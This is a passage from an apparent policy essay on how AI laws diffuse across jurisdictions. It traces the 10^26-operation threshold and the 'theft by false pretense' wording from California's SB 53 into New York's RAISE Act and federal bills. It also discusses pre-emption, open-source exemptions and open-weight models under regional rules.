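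South Korea is one of the better examples of the de jure effect. Like the EU's law, its AI Basic Act, which took effect in January 2026, places extra duties on "high-impact" uses such as hiring and lending. It also requires companies to label AI-generated content, and larger foreign companies to appoint a local representative. But unlike the EU's law, it doesn't ban any uses of AI, and its largest fine is 30 million won, or about $20,000. The EU can fine the provider of a general-purpose model at least 700 times as much.

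South Korea's duties for the most powerful models begin at 10^26 operations, which is the American threshold; the EU's is 10^25. The country seems to have combined European categories with the American threshold and set much lighter penalties than either the EU or the American rules. This mixture is hard to classify as a Brussels effect or a California effect.

The evidence of borrowing is clearer in Brazil. Siegmann and Anderljung report that the politician in charge of an AI bill in the lower house called the EU's efforts the main inspiration for the proposal. The Senate passed its own bill, which sorts uses of AI by risk, in December 2024.

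Other countries have chosen lighter rules. Japan's 2025 law on AI sets out principles and lets the government investigate, but it imposes no fines. Canada's proposed AI law lapsed in January 2025 when the prime minister suspended Parliament. In 2024, Britain's government promised legislation on the most powerful models and then put it off.

China hasn't clearly followed the EU either. It regulated recommendation algorithms in 2022, and its requirement to label AI-generated content took effect in September 2025, eleven months before Europe's. Siegmann and Anderljung had noted that China's early start reduced its need to copy. Their prediction about the path into American law was more accurate, since states acted first and members of Congress then drew on state laws, although mainly on California's text.

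### Following the text from California to Congress

The threshold of 10^26 operations entered American policy in October 2023, when President Joe Biden ordered developers of models trained with more computation than that to report to the government. Trump revoked the order in January 2025, but California's legislators had already put the threshold into SB 1047. The table shows how later laws and bills adopted it and other markers.

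| Text | Training threshold | People killed or seriously injured | Property damage | Time to report an incident |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SB 1047, final text (2024) | 10^26 operations and $100 million | "Mass casualties" | $500 million | 72 hours |
| RAISE Act, as first passed (June 2025) | 10^26 operations and $100 million | 100 | $1 billion | 72 hours |
| SB 53 (September 2025) | 10^26 operations | More than 50 | $1 billion | 15 days |
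| RAISE Act, as amended (March 2026) | 10^26 operations | More than 50 | $1 billion | 72 hours |
| Great American AI Act, draft (June 2026) | 10^26 operations | More than 50 | $1 billion | 15 days |
| FRONTIER Act (July 2026) | 10^26 operations | More than 50 | $1 billion | 72 hours |

New York's legislature passed the first version of the RAISE Act three months before California enacted SB 53. Davis Wright Tremaine's *California Enacts AI Frontier Model Disclosure Law* (2025) describes SB 53 as mirroring the New York bill. California State Assembly staff analysed an earlier version of SB 53 that set the threshold at more than 100 people, close to New York's figure, and required audits from 2030. Legislators had lowered the threshold to 50 by the time of a later Assembly analysis.

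New York then copied California. Governor Kathy Hochul complained that the RAISE Act imposed broad duties "without adequate specificity", according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026) explains that she signed the act in December 2025 only after legislators agreed to amend it.

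The amendments in the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* repealed and replaced the original text. Most of the new definitions match almost word for word those in SB 53, which is reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025). Legislators also copied some of California's opening remarks about why the law was needed.

Both states could have chosen numbers as round as 50 and $1 billion by coincidence, so unusual wording is better evidence of copying. Both states' definitions of catastrophic risk cover a model that commits certain crimes, including "theft by false pretense", without human oversight. Two groups of drafters would be very unlikely to think of that phrase independently when writing about AI catastrophes. The phrase also appears in the June 2026 federal draft and in the FRONTIER Act.

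New York made some changes of its own. It set up an office in its Department of Financial Services to administer the law. Large developers must pay the office's costs and tell it who owns them. Penalties for repeat violations can reach $3 million, compared with $1 million in California.

Illinois's SB 315 follows the same pattern, with a 72-hour deadline and yearly outside audits, according to the Future of Privacy Forum. The proposed Massachusetts reviews also use the thresholds of 50 people and $1 billion. Virginia considered a bill to license private organisations that would verify developers' safety work, but enacted only a study. The licensing idea later appeared in the federal bills.

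The federal sponsors at first copied California's SB 53 loosely. Their June draft, the U.S. House of Representatives' *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (2026), kept the numerical thresholds for catastrophic risk but dropped the condition that the harm come from a single incident. It also dropped two of SB 53's three exclusions from catastrophic risk. The FRONTIER Act, which they introduced in the U.S. House of Representatives seven weeks later, restored the condition and both exclusions. One of the restored exclusions covers harm that a model causes in combination with other software, if the model didn't materially contribute. That could matter to open developers, since they can't control what software other people combine with their models.

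The sponsors' draft used the test for large companies in California's SB 53, $500 million in annual revenue, but they replaced it in the FRONTIER Act with tests of revenue and spending over three years. They also changed the reporting deadline from California's 15 days to the 72 hours that New York and Illinois require. Anthropic's leaked draft also used the thresholds of 50 people and $1 billion.

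### Copying or common authorship?

Learning explains New York's decision least well of Shipan and Volden's four mechanisms. Hochul signed the RAISE Act nearly two weeks before California's SB 53 took effect, so nobody could know whether the California law worked. She could only have learned that a governor could sign such a law without an industry revolt.

Competition is more plausible, because matching California's rules would save developers money and make New York look less hostile to them. Andrews reports in *Hochul enacts New York's AI safety and transparency bill* that the changes followed pressure from technology companies, while the bill's sponsors wanted stronger safeguards. The threat of coercion may also have contributed. Trump had signed his order against state AI laws eight days earlier, and a law like California's may have seemed easier to defend.

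Advocates can also bring the same text from one legislature to another. A California Legislature analysis names three groups as the source of SB 53: Economic Security California Action, Encode and the Secure AI Project. Encode also campaigned for New York's RAISE Act. Anthropic proposed an early form of SB 53's revenue exemption before it wrote its own federal draft. Comparing the finished laws can't show whether New York's legislators took the wording directly from California or received it from a lobbyist, but early drafts and correspondence might.

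If several legislatures had studied the problem separately and reached the same rule, their agreement would be some evidence that the rule was sensible. But if the same few people supplied the text each time, five laws are hardly better evidence than one, and any mistake in the original spreads to the copies. By Kaplan's account, most of 2026's Claude models fall below 10^26 operations, so every text in the table has the same gap.

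Shared authors may also explain why SB 53 resembles the voluntary code of practice that accompanies the EU's AI Act. The Commission published the code in July 2025, less than three months before California enacted SB 53. Under both documents, developers are expected to write a safety framework, set thresholds for dangerous abilities, report serious incidents and protect unreleased weights.

The code is more demanding than SB 53. It applies to models trained with 10^25 operations or more, and it covers harmful manipulation of people, which SB 53 leaves out. Developers who sign the code promise not to release a model unless they judge the risks acceptable, whereas SB 53 mainly requires developers to publish a plan and follow it. But SB 53 gives the public more information, because much of what developers must report under the code goes only to the Commission's AI Office.

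SB 53 was meant to carry out the recommendations of the 2025 California report on frontier AI, according to another California Legislature analysis. Some of the experts who worked on that report also worked on the code. Rishi Bommasani, a lead writer of the report, was a vice-chair of the group that drafted the code's transparency chapter. The report lists Anka Reuel as a writer, and Yoshua Bengio and Markus Anderljung as reviewers of its draft. All three helped lead the drafting of the code's safety chapter, and Anderljung also co-wrote the 2022 study of the Brussels effect.

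The two texts also share a source, the safety frameworks that the major developers already published voluntarily, as California's legislators noted in SB 53. Officials in Brussels and Sacramento were both turning this practice into a rule, so the resemblance is fairly weak evidence that California copied Europe.

### Retreats and pre-emption

Governments can also follow one another in abandoning rules, and Gilardi suggests studying this as a form of diffusion. In 2024 Colorado became the first American state to pass a broad law on high-risk uses of AI, such as hiring and lending. It required developers and users of these systems to take reasonable care to prevent discrimination, and was closer to the EU's approach than SB 53 is.

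Few states copied Colorado's AI law. Virginia's legislature passed a similar bill in 2025, but the governor vetoed it. Texas began with a similar proposal but enacted a much narrower one. Colorado postponed its own law, then replaced it in 2026 with a narrower version before the original took effect.

SB 53 probably spread more easily than Colorado's law because it has fewer opponents. It applies to a handful of very large developers, one of which supported it. Colorado's law would have affected any bank, hospital or employer that used AI for important decisions, and every state has many of these.

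The EU has also retreated on some AI rules. The Commission withdrew its proposed AI liability directive in 2025, and the Digital Omnibus postponed the rules on high-risk uses. As Shipan and Volden point out, policymakers can't learn from a policy that nobody has tried. Other countries can't yet see whether the EU's high-risk rules work, so they will have to wait, copy them untested or write their own. The delay matters less for open models, because the EU's duties on general-purpose models are already in force.

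Pre-emption is the clearest case of coercion. Tobacco companies deliberately sought weak state laws that would block stricter local ones, and critics of federal AI bills fear a similar result. But proposals in Congress have become narrower. The 2025 plan would have blocked most state AI laws for ten years. The June 2026 draft would have blocked only laws that specifically regulate AI model development, and only for three years. The FRONTIER Act would override state rules on the subjects it covers.

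The June draft would have left states free to regulate what happens after a model's release, including its distribution. A state could perhaps have forbidden cloud companies to host a dangerous open model, but it could not have required the developer to test the model before publishing it, when testing is most useful.

New York and Illinois went ahead with AI safety laws despite Trump's December 2025 order, though the order may have discouraged other states from trying, which is harder to detect. Federal law could also change state rules without overriding them. California and New York can let developers follow a federal incident-reporting rule instead of the state's if the federal rule is at least as strict. California's SB 53 also directs the state department that reviews its definitions to align them with federal ones where that fits the law's purposes.

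### Exemptions spread too

California's Digital Age Assurance Act, passed in 2025, requires operating system providers to ask for a user's age during account setup and to pass an age range to apps. Apple and Microsoft can do this fairly easily, but volunteers maintain many versions of the free operating system Linux, some of which have no central user accounts. *Supporting Openness & Safety* (Slater, 2026) describes how open-source developers persuaded legislators to amend the law.

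The amended law doesn't treat someone as an operating system provider if they distribute the software under a licence that lets people "copy, redistribute, and modify" it. Colorado's age law has a similar exemption. Open-source developers had objected to the requirements in both states, so the same advocates may again have taken an idea to two legislatures. The EU's Cyber Resilience Act also largely excludes open-source software supplied outside commercial activity, and it has lighter rules for some organisations that look after open-source projects.

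These laws don't regulate AI models, but legislators could reuse their wording to write an exemption for openly licensed models. Unlike SB 53's revenue threshold, an exemption based on the licence would cover Alibaba's openly licensed models despite the company's size, but not a small start-up's closed models. Kimi K3 would be harder to classify because its licence places conditions on large hosts.

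Slater argues that duties should match what each party knows and controls, and he doesn't want a blanket exemption for open models. Age checks suit this principle well, because a company that sells computers or runs an app store can often do what a volunteer programmer can't. But only the developer can test a powerful model for dangerous abilities before the weights are public, so copying the age-law exemption into an AI safety law would remove a duty that nobody else could take over.

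### When weights cross borders and duties don't

A closed developer can offer different versions of a model in different countries, or withhold it from some. An open developer publishes one file, and people everywhere can download it. If the EU required developers to change how they train models, an open developer would have to make the change for everyone or try to keep its model out of Europe.

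In July 2024 Meta announced that it would withhold its multimodal models, which handle images as well as text, from the EU, and blamed unpredictable regulation. The main dispute was over whether privacy law allowed Meta to train on Europeans' posts, not over the AI Act. When Meta released Llama 3.2 that September, its terms gave people living in the EU and companies based there no rights to the multimodal versions, although they could still use the text-only ones. Meta applied the same exclusion to Llama 4 in April 2025. All the Llama 4 models handle images, so the exclusion covered the whole family.

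Other people soon posted copies of these models online, where Europeans could download them. Hobbyists could ignore Meta's terms, so the exclusion mostly affected careful businesses. Those that wanted an open model able to read images could switch to versions of Alibaba's Qwen that had no such restriction. If they did, a European privacy dispute would have helped one open developer at the expense of another, with no obvious effect on closed ones.

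Europeans could also use products that other companies built on the withheld models. But under the Commission's guidelines, if a developer clearly excludes the EU and another company builds the model into a product sold there, the second company counts as the model's provider. Because of Meta's exclusion, a small software firm could have to summarise training data it has never seen, a task Meta is much better able to do.

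New York's amended law applies to frontier models "developed, deployed, or operating" even partly in the state. An open model operates wherever someone runs it, so a server in Manhattan might bring a Chinese developer under the law if the model was trained with more than 10^26 operations. New York would struggle to collect a fine from a company with no American office or assets. A foreign developer of a closed model could lose its New York customers, so it has more reason to cooperate than an open developer that earns nothing from the server.

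New York also expects that developers will know less about altered copies of their models. In a memo quoted in Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025), Hochul wrote that a developer reporting an incident with a model modified by an unaffiliated third party may explain the limits of its knowledge. The amended law's reporting section doesn't repeat this, so open developers may have to rely on the new office to accept such explanations.

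The kind of duty that spreads matters as much as the number of governments that adopt it. If governments copy one another's duties on developers, developers in a single country that refuses can still supply open weights to everyone else, and might gain users in the countries that adopted the rules. By contrast, each government can enforce duties on hosting companies against the data centres on its own territory. Countries that adopted a hosting rule could therefore restrict ordinary business use of a model within their borders, even if its developer was based elsewhere and ignored the rule.
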